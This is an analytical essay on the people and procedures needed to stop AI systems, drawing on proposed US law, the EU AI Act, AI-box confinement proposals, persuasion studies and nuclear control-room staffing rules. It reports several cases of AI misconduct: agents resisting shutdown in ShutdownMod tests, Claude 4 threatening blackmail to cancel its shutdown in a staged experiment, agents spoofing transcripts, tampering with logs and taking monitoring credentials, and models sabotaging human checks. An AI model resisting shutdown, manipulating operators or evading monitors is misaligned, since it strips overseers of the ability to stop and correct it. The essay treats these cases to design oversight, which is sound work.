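Anthropic had said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set by statute. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a stopping power specifically for AI. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical capability to:

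- stop inference, the process by which a model produces its output;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

Regulators would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These could greatly reduce the harm from false stops.

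The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order a stop after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the order would have to be proportionate to it. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and operators where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would check this through an audit, inspection or similar review.

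A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court within 60 days to review the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

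Obeying first and arguing later is right for an emergency, because the staff at the controls do not have to judge whether the order is lawful. But a company that petitions at the last moment could wait a week after a false stop and then receive no answer.

The bill would regulate equipment but contains almost nothing about the people who use it. It has no rule on how many people must be on duty, what training they need, how long they may work or whether they must be independent of the product's managers. It neither gives any employee the authority to stop a system nor protects one who does. A company could apparently comply by keeping a tested shutdown program with nobody on duty to run it. The bill also sets no deadline in hours for carrying out an order, though the daily fines would discourage delay.

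The bill also has no provision on restarting a system. A successful petition could end an order, but the bill does not specify what evidence should count or who should examine it. Anthropic's engineers would have faced much the same uncertainty under it as they did in June.

They might not have faced an order under the bill, because it defines a covered incident narrowly. The first kind is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A jailbroken model that helps a user find software flaws probably fits none of these. The Secretary must also find that an incident has already occurred, so a well-founded warning would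 not be enough.

The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) contrasts this exclusion with the Hugging Face attack, which began inside such a test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, since under the bill red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Responders should not have to resolve that point during an attack. The exclusion is reasonable in purpose, because testers provoke dangerous behaviour deliberately and should not have to report every success. It would serve that purpose just as well if it ended as soon as a system reached outside its test environment.

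The bill's revenue requirement may also exclude new models. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would have excluded Fable, which earned nothing in 2025. Regulators could correct this, since the bill requires them to update its definitions every year.

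In late November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, just elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Overseers in the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to regulating the people who oversee AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The "stop" function must halt the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

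Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to consider that using it may present a risk. A hospital, for example, has to suspend diagnostic software that it suspects is dangerous. This threshold is much lower than the American bill's, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident.

The articles leave most of a shutdown team's organisation open. They set no hours, response time or minimum team size, though one could argue that an exhausted overseer working alone lacks the "necessary support". The EU does require two people for a different task. Under Article 14, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

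Perez notes that the Act also does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. Giving overseers legal authority does not guarantee that they will use it, as the explosion in the H2Tools record showed.

As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 for the second. Whether Articles 14 and 26 bind a company in December 2026 depends on whether that postponement was adopted.

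### What Perez found in forty legal instruments

Perez argues that a law on stopping AI has to specify what people can physically stop and from where, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence. The June case shows why the last three matter. Anthropic could cut off access within hours, but it disagreed with the government about who should have the final word on the model's safety and what evidence that decision should rest on.

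Few laws cover these questions. Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. South Korea's law, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown only when a government agency requests one. Among leading developers' safety frameworks, Perez found none that provides for halting a model already in operation. OpenAI's paging rules from August provide for pausing its own tests and training, but OpenAI published them separately from its safety framework.

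Perez examined about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Two language models from different companies coded each incident independently, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the incidents.

Where a stop had been possible, the coding also recorded what was missing. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened but lacked clear legal authority, while for robots, vehicles and AI agents, the technical means were more often missing. A company that runs agents should therefore probably test its controls before spending much time on the wording of its authority rules.

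The 80% figure is not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI systems, because the database collects harms and is much less likely to include an incident that someone prevented by stopping the system in time. Many of the incidents, such as a fake video that spreads online, also had no operator who could have been on duty. The coding may contain errors too, since two language models may make the same mistakes even if different companies built them, and deciding whether someone could have stopped a system involves guesswork when a news report leaves out who controlled it. The split between missing authority and missing equipment is a useful rough guide, but the percentages are not a sound basis for setting staffing levels.

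Perez is sceptical of laws that only put a person in charge of a machine. He cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that such policies make algorithms seem legitimate by promising a check that people cannot perform. He also borrows the term "liability sponge" for a worker who absorbs the blame for a system without having real control over it. A shutdown operator without working controls would be a liability sponge. Perez's proposals begin with the controls. He calls for a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at several points, an emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, and access for regulators to the evidence. He would also require backup measures for when a stop fails.

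### A plan that lets junior staff pause training

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives a more detailed plan for the people involved. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The emergency procedure would work as follows.

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk may halt the training run, however junior they are.
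2. The request goes to a single point of contact, who carries out the pause. Senior staff take turns in this post.
3. The staff who asked for the pause justify it to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams, for example within an hour.
4. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a designated government official within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people.
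5. If nobody has resolved the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to resume. The technical team must first present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk.

The president could also order a halt, but only through the same point of contact. The project would cut its data centres off from outside networks, so a remote shutdown switch would be impossible.

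Junior staff get this authority because they are likely to see the danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Employment law would not give them the same power. The US Supreme Court held in 1980 that workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but she notes that this right does not let them halt a whole project.

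A spy, or an employee who opposed the project, could abuse this power by repeatedly pretending to be worried about safety to delay the work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing junior staff only to request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. That would prevent some sabotage, but it would be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes. She leans towards letting everyone order a pause immediately, with senior approval required for pauses of more than an hour to limit the damage. This seems better for a training run, but it would be harder to defend for a model that hospitals rely on, because even a short unnecessary stop could hurt people.

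The single point of contact is a weakness because no pause could happen while that person is asleep or ill. The plan is also unclear about whether that person may refuse a pause. If they may, the junior employee can only request one.

The plan also leaves unclear what happens at the end of the first hour if staff have neither the senior approval needed to extend the pause nor the safety case needed to resume the run. A dangerous run could then restart by default because a manager did not answer the phone. It would be safer to keep the run paused until someone with restart authority approves resuming it.

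The point of contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The junior staff who are supposed to raise the alarm would not have this protection, because they work with the model every day.

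## Proposals to keep operators out of contact with the AI

Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that the point of contact should not interact with the model while on duty is a form of contact isolation, an idea older than today's chatbots.

1. The AI system can communicate with the people who oversee it.
2. It may gain from not being stopped.
3. It can persuade some people.
4. So whoever can stop it should not converse with it.

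The argument for isolating operators applies even if the AI isn't malicious. An agent that is good at explaining itself convincingly may do so to the person about to interrupt it, simply because it has a task to finish. The argument also applies if only some operators can be persuaded, because a team cannot know in advance whether the operator on duty is one of them.

### Oracles and boxes

The idea grew out of work on how people might use a highly intelligent AI while keeping it confined. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle cannot move money or open a valve itself, so it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, which makes those people part of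 the security system.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) argues that developers would have to decide who may communicate with the system, and by what means, based on how intelligent they think it is. Past some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should have no two-way conversations. At a higher level, people should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. An image, for example, can hide a message or an attack on the software that displays it.

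Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collected more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranged them in layers, like the defences of a nuclear power station. His operators do talk to the AI, but under these rules, among others:

- No single person may let the AI out, and a group discusses any communication with it.
- A supervisor oversees each operator, much as air traffic control oversees pilots.
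- The project protects operators' personal information.
- Delays in communication give operators time to think.
- Operators follow written procedures and carry no unauthorised disks in or out.
- Software monitors the operators for drowsiness, changes in emotion and illegal access to data.

Turchin leaves much of the stopping to automatic triggers, one of which responds to any attempt by the AI to manipulate its way out. Once halted, the AI stays off until its owners decide to restart it. He also suggests cutting the power by default unless people confirm every hour or so that the system may continue. Stopping the AI should be easier than letting it out, and under these rules it may require no one, while letting it out requires several people. The rules do not cover how to choose operators or when to replace them, which is a gap because someone who has talked to the same system every day for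 a year may be easier to persuade than a newcomer.

The argument for many layers is that if they fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10,000 times. But four operators who have all read the same persuasive message are not independent, and adding a fifth reader would help much less than adding a fifth independent layer. Turchin himself thinks that a project that needs confinement has most likely failed already, and that confinement might offer something like a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

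### Whether an AI would try to prevent a stop

A company can easily remove the chat window, but people can still read an agent's words in logs, code comments and the written reasoning that monitors display. Agents may also find other routes, as OpenAI's did in July. Those agents used the routes to reach one another rather than to lobby staff, but a team should not assume that it has closed every route.

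Whether an AI gains from staying on is more disputed. The classic argument is that a system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so most systems would avoid being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, and if one of them is respect for what people want, allowing the shutdown may serve its goals better overall. He disputes the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, and he thinks the evidence for it is thin. But he grants that experiments give some support to a weaker claim, that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The weaker claim is enough reason for a shutdown team to take precautions.

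An agent can resist shutdown by ignoring an order to stop or by trying to prevent anyone from giving one. Keeping operators out of contact with the agent helps only against the second kind of resistance, but most measurements are of the first. The largest recent set comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 63,000 tests on seven models. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and gave each agent a way to check that the request came from its trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The worst rate for any model on any set was 11.7%. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often because they prioritized the task.

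Agents that disobeyed usually kept working without openly refusing. In a smaller set of runs without the check, non-compliance was much more common, and 77% of those cases took this form. Such an agent isn't trying to persuade anyone, and an operator who can revoke its credentials does not have to argue with it. The tests could not show whether an agent would have tried to prevent the order, because the order had already arrived.

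The best-known evidence that an AI may try to prevent its own shutdown is a staged experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad describes. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. To make this threat, the model had to know who would shut it down, know a secret about him and be able to message him. Contact isolation would have blocked the message, and Turchin's protection of personal data would have kept the secret from the model.

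Operators may still want to send the agent an order, if only to let it close its files properly. They can do that without receiving anything back, but the order needs a signature that the agent can verify. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake, unverifiable orders in files that agents were reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. An outsider could cause false stops the same way.

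### The AI-box games

For years, the main evidence that an AI could persuade a guard to release it came from a role-playing game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, began playing an AI locked in a computer, exchanging text messages with a volunteer who played the gatekeeper. According to *The AGI Containment Problem*, he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out even though they had a financial incentive to refuse, and other players later repeated the result. By his own account, Yudkowsky won three of five games and then stopped playing.

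These games are weak evidence. There were very few of them, and the players kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers also knew that the danger was imaginary. At most, the games suggest that some people who expect to resist will fail. The argument for contact isolation requires only that, but the games give no usable estimate of how often it would happen.

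The games make an operator's position look better than it is. A gatekeeper wins by doing nothing, because the AI stays in the box, but an operator has to act to stop a dangerous system that is already running. The AI therefore doesn't need her consent and only has to create enough doubt to delay her. A default stop puts her back in the gatekeeper's position, because the system stops unless someone is persuaded to keep it running.

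### How far language models persuade people

Experiments with real language models are much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

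The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

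If operators have to read messages from the system, the team could limit the length of those messages and delay them, as Turchin proposed. The system would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater. The delay helps only if the team has already paused the system, because otherwise it gives a dangerous agent more time to act.

Operators who can read the AI's messages but not reply to them could still be persuaded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with a single 200-word message written by the same model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive for one model and 52% for another, so the message alone had roughly two-thirds of the effect. This supports the warning about log files. Strict contact isolation would have to withhold the AI's prose from operators, including its written reasoning, and show them counts and measurements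 instead.

The persuasion need not be deliberate. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that conversations shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. During his conversations with it, he came to believe that it was sentient, and he went public. He was only one of many people who tested such systems, but he was doing oversight work, and someone who believes that a system can suffer may hesitate to switch it off.

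Other studies concern people reviewing an AI's work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned an answer, the model often defended it with more figures, then apologies and flattery, and then a still wider range of appeals. The researchers advise reviewers to check facts outside the chat. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case the model's persistence was not necessarily a fault. Walsh's account also illustrates the pressure reviewers face without saying how many consultants changed their minds.

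Reviewers can also lower their guard without being persuaded to. Perez reports that in exercises where models tried to sabotage human checks on their work, the models succeeded as much because evaluators grew inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful.

### A trained operator with a fixed rule

None of these experiments put a trained operator with a fixed rule in front of a model that was trying to keep itself running. Most participants were members of the public who were recruited online and paid to discuss politics or imaginary choices. They had no procedure to follow, no colleague beside them and little to lose by changing their minds. Shifting someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is also very different from persuading a reactor operator not to press a button.

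Some evidence suggests that training would help. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller with people who already knew the issue well, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* found that participants became less persuaded by a model as the experiment went on, perhaps because they had come to recognise its style. An operator might develop the same resistance but lose it when the company installs a new model.

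A fixed rule should help more, because it gives an operator a reason to ignore explanations however good they are. Suppose that after an alert she puts the chance that the agent is dangerous at 5%, and her threshold for stopping it is 1%. In odds, these are 1 to 19 and 1 to 99. An explanation from the agent would justify letting it run only if a harmless agent were more than 99/19, or about 5.2, times as likely as a dangerous one to give it. But a dangerous agent that writes well can give much the same explanation as a harmless one. The ratio is then close to 1, and the explanation should hardly change her estimate.

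An operator loses little by never reading the agent's claims about facts that a colleague can check elsewhere, provided that the colleague does check them. If the agent writes that tonight's test permits the traffic, for example, the colleague can look up the test's settings. The settings are good evidence, while the agent's statement is useful only as a hint about where to look.

### Operators who depend on others for evidence

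The main objection to contact isolation is that an operator who sees nothing of the system has to rely on information from other people and programs, and the agent may mislead them instead. The operator would then still be deceived, but indirectly, and would be less able to notice it.

The July attack is evidence for this worry. Wijk and colleagues found that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their test into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Two of these investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of their report, states that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A trusted colleague who honestly summarised those transcripts for an operator could have passed on false evidence.

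One reply is to add an observer who is not part of the conversation. People discussing the AI-box games online have proposed a second gatekeeper who reads the transcripts but has no other contact with the AI or the first gatekeeper. The AI and the first gatekeeper might not know that the second exists. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with software as the observer. Its 120 participants made choices, such as whom to hire or which files a coding assistant could access, with advice from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. The AI achieved that goal 65.4% of the time. The figure fell to 30.4% when a second model read the conversation and privately warned the participant of manipulation.

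The second model was weaker than the one it watched, which is encouraging for teams that oversee very capable systems, but the manipulation still worked in three cases out of ten. The warnings also made participants 8.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to follow good advice from an honest AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. An observer who counts such tactics could therefore fail to notice that a colleague has been swayed.

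Another proposal is to give the people who decide on a shutdown secure rooms and channels, so that an AI with access to phones and office networks cannot follow their plans. If they discuss the shutdown on the company's ordinary chat system, the AI may read the messages and be warned. In July, OpenAI's agents got hold of credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools.

### Dividing the team

A more thorough reply to the objection separates investigation from decision by using two groups. Investigators read transcripts, examine the agent's files and question it if necessary. Deciders hold the switch and see only a fixed set of measurements, such as connections to machines outside the test, new administrator accounts and whether every monitor is still reporting. A written rule sets the level at which each measurement requires a stop.

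The design depends on what the investigators may tell the deciders. If the investigators can cancel a stop, an agent that persuades them has in effect persuaded the deciders too. The investigators should therefore be able to add reasons to stop but not remove any.

As an invented example, suppose the measurements reveal 70% of dangerous incidents, and investigators who have not been deceived find 60% of the rest. The team then catches 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88%. If the agent deceives every investigator, the team still catches 70%. If the deceived investigators could also veto a stop, the team might catch none, which is why a veto is much more dangerous than a missed report.

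The rule would cause more false stops, because the deciders will stop the agent even when an investigator knows that tonight's test allows the traffic. Where a stop could hurt people, the rule would have to begin with a milder step, such as revoking one set of credentials. The team can consider everything the investigators know when it decides on a restart, because nobody has to hurry then and the stopped agent cannot make further arguments. But what the agent wrote earlier is still in the logs, and Turchin warns that even reading the logs of a stopped superintelligent AI could help it escape.

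The measurements also have to come from an independent channel, or the agent can deceive both groups at once. Safety officers at rocket ranges have their own tracking and command links for a similar reason. Even accurate measurements will miss a danger that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's agents left their messages on a package server they were supposed to use, so a count of connections to forbidden machines would not have revealed the message board. Investigators can propose new measurements after discovering such a gap, but the team should adopt them between incidents, when no agent is under suspicion and nobody is arguing for an exception.

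Deciders can go home to their families and talk freely to their colleagues about most things, so this kind of isolation is much easier to bear than a winter at a polar station. It does complicate the rota, especially for a small team, which will be tempted to let people alternate between investigating and deciding. Someone who has spent a week questioning an agent should probably not hold its switch the week after, because *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect on opinions remained after a month.

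## Nuclear reactor control rooms

Nuclear regulators require enough qualified people in the control room, and require them to be awake and practised in emergencies that most of them will never see. In the United States, much of this is federal law, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. Regulators have never had to keep operators out of contact with the reactor, because a reactor does not try to persuade anyone.

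### The scram

Control rods absorb neutrons and so regulate the chain reaction that heats a reactor. A scram, or reactor trip, drives all the rods into the core at once and ends the chain reaction within seconds. In the most common US design, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If the magnets lose current, through a deliberate cut or a power failure, the rods fall in under their own weight and stop the reactor.

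An automatic protection system trips the reactor when pressure, temperature or another measured quantity crosses a set limit. Designers often put four sensors on each quantity and require two to agree, so that one broken sensor can neither cause an unnecessary trip nor block a necessary one. Operators can also trip the reactor with a switch in the control room.

The automatic system is fast enough for faults that develop in seconds, but it responds only to the quantities that engineers chose to measure. An operator can act on a report of a fire, or because she knows that the last working pump is about to fail. She can also shut the reactor down when the automatic trip fails. On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey sent a trip signal, but both circuit breakers stuck closed instead of cutting the current. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half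 a minute later. The manual switch worked because it opened the breakers through a second device, which the automatic signal did not use.

Investigators then found that the automatic trip had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed, because an operator had used the switch at almost the same moment and the reactor had stopped as expected. The NRC afterwards told every plant to formally review each trip, using set criteria for restarting and stating clearly who decides whether to restart.

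The emergency continues after a scram because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. At first this is about 6% of full power, or nearly 200 megawatts for a large reactor. The crew has to remove that heat for days, or the fuel can melt.

### Who must be in the room

The present staffing levels date from a July 1983 rule that the NRC created after the accident at Three Mile Island. The search for the smallest adequate crew drew on job analyses, estimates of accident risk and a survey of American and foreign practice, according to *Task HF1*, an NRC history of the rule. The rule, section 50.54(m) of NRC regulations, distinguishes operators, who work the controls, from senior operators, who may also direct other licensed staff. These are some of the minimums for each shift.

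| Plant | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, shut down | 1 | 1 |
| One unit, running | 2 | 2 |
| Two units with one control room, both running | 2 | 3 |
| Two units with separate control rooms, both running | 3 | 4 |

Some of these people can be elsewhere on the site. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times unless the unit is in cold shutdown or refuelling, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995). Another licensed person must stay at the controls. NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) covered this requirement before Three Mile Island.

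The 1995 notice describes a crew that broke the rule while its reactor was at power. Both operators left the control room, leaving the senior operator with three unlicensed trainees, two at the controls and one at the senior operator's desk. The room would not have looked understaffed, because four people were present. One trainee realised that nobody licensed was supervising him, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back.

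Plant procedures, which follow an industry standard that the NRC endorses, give the operator at the controls the authority and the duty to shut down the reactor, without a manager's permission, if she judges that its safety is in jeopardy. In an emergency, section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations also lets the plant depart from the binding technical limits in its licence. The action must be immediately needed to protect the public, and no permitted action that would protect people adequately can be immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure beforehand, so even a senior executive cannot approve it without a licence. The company must report the departure to the NRC within an hour.

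### Hours and rest

Part 26 of the regulations limits the working hours of operators, guards and some maintenance and emergency staff. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets these maximums:

- 16 hours in any 24;
- 26 hours in any 48;
- 72 hours in any seven days.

Staff must have at least ten hours off between shifts, or eight if a crew is changing its schedule. They must also have at least 34 consecutive hours off in any nine-day period.

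A person could stay within these limits and still work 70 hours every week, so the company must also either guarantee days off or limit average weekly hours. Under the first option, operators on 12-hour shifts must get an average of two and a half days off a week over a shift cycle of at most six weeks, which leaves 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours, a week. Under the second, the company limits their average to 54 hours a week, also over at most six weeks.

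The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had asked for the average to run over a calendar quarter, according to the Federal Register (2011). An average of 54 hours over 13 weeks allows 702 hours, enough for nine 72-hour weeks in a row followed by a month of light work. The same average over six weeks allows 324 hours, enough for only four such weeks.

The rule also defines what counts as work. A company may exclude the handover between shifts from work hours, but not time spent waiting for a late replacement. A break counts as work unless the person has a real opportunity to sleep and a suitable place to do it. If an operator at home gives unscheduled advice by telephone during a break, the company may treat the break as uninterrupted for up to about 30 minutes of advice, but beyond that the call counts as work.

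The protection is weakest during an outage, when a unit is shut down for refuelling or repairs. For the first 60 days, operators working on the outage need only three days off in every 15. On 12-hour shifts they could work 144 hours in those 15 days, or about 67 hours a week. Companies can also waive the limits for an individual. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* explains that a supervisor must first assess the person, within the four hours before the limit is reached, and find that they are not fatigued. Supervisors who are short of staff have an obvious reason to conclude that someone is not fatigued, so each year the company must review everyone who received more than one waiver, and use the hours and waivers to check whether it employs enough people.

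### The regulatory overhaul

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300). As of early December 2026, the order seems to have changed neither the minimum crew for existing reactors nor the limits on working hours. The NRC amended the hours rule in March 2026 but kept the same limits. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order came in October and concerns the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

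Two pending proposals go further. One, from June, would let plants replace the ordinary limits on work hours with other fatigue controls for up to 60 days when outside conditions force staff to remain on site, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC offered similar exemptions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but each plant had to apply. Some exception is reasonable because a relief crew may be unable to reach the plant, but 60 days is a long time for the people on site to depend on whatever controls their employer has devised.

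The other proposal would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). It would apply to both existing and new plants. The public could comment until 9 November, according to *NRC Speeds Up Nuclear License Reviews for Cleaner Energy Rush*. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the expected dates for the final versions as 12 January 2027 for the June proposal and 31 March for the other.

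New reactor designs can already follow a different set of rules, Part 53, which the NRC published in March 2026. The company draws up a staffing plan for its design and must maintain that staffing once the NRC approves the plan, according to the eCFR text. The rules differ between plants that rely on operators to limit an accident and plants that do not. The NRC's proposal for microreactors would go further. Pillsbury notes that a company could design its own fitness-for-duty programme if, for example, the reactor could get through an accident without operator action and stay below a set radiation dose. Relaxing the rules on staff makes sense where safety depends less on them, provided that the claim about the design is correct.

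### Rotation and the training crew

US plants commonly divide their operators into five or six crews on 12-hour shifts, with one crew in training at any time. The table shows a possible five-week cycle for one crew. The other four crews follow the same cycle, each starting a week after the last, so one crew is always on duty.

| Week | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
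| 1 | Night | Night | Night | Night | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Day | Day | Day | Off | Night | Night | Night |
| 3 | Off | Off | Off | Day | Day | Day | Day |
| 4 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 5 | Training | Training | Training | Training | Training | Off | Off |

Over five weeks the crew works 14 shifts and trains for 40 hours, assuming eight-hour training days, for an average of 41.6 hours a week. But the second week totals exactly 72 hours, so an operator who stayed an hour late that Wednesday to cover for a colleague could not legally work all three nights that weekend without a waiver.

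Staffing the four licensed positions of a single running unit with five crews takes 20 people, before allowing for illness or holidays. Four crews could cover every shift, but operators would then have to train on their days off, and the plant would have nobody to call on when a crew was short.

To get a licence, a candidate must pass a written examination and an operating test, usually after more than a year of training. According to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the agency recently moved the questions on general reactor theory into each site's written examination and tied the grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely to their importance for safety.

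Licensed operators take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years, and they must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Under the eCFR licence conditions, anyone who works fewer must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full plant tour and the handover procedures, before returning to duty.

Crews spend much of the training week in a simulator. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, in the eCFR, uses the term "plant-referenced" for a simulator that imitates the crew's own plant, with the same consoles, and lets the crew use its own procedures. Instructors can simulate a burst pipe, a loss of power or an automatic trip that fails, as at Salem. Crews need this practice because real trips are now rare. An American reactor trips less than once a year on average, so each of five crews can expect to handle less than one trip every five years.

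### Three Mile Island

A simulator prepares a crew only for the emergencies its designers thought to include. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and within about eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, but it meant only that the valve had been sent the signal to close.

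Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, and concluded that the system had too much water. Their training had stressed never letting this tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The system was actually losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in it was pushing water up into the tank. Within minutes the operators shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from another.

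More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the valve and had a backup valve closed. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it put much of the blame on their training, the control room's design and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but no such warning reached Three Mile Island.

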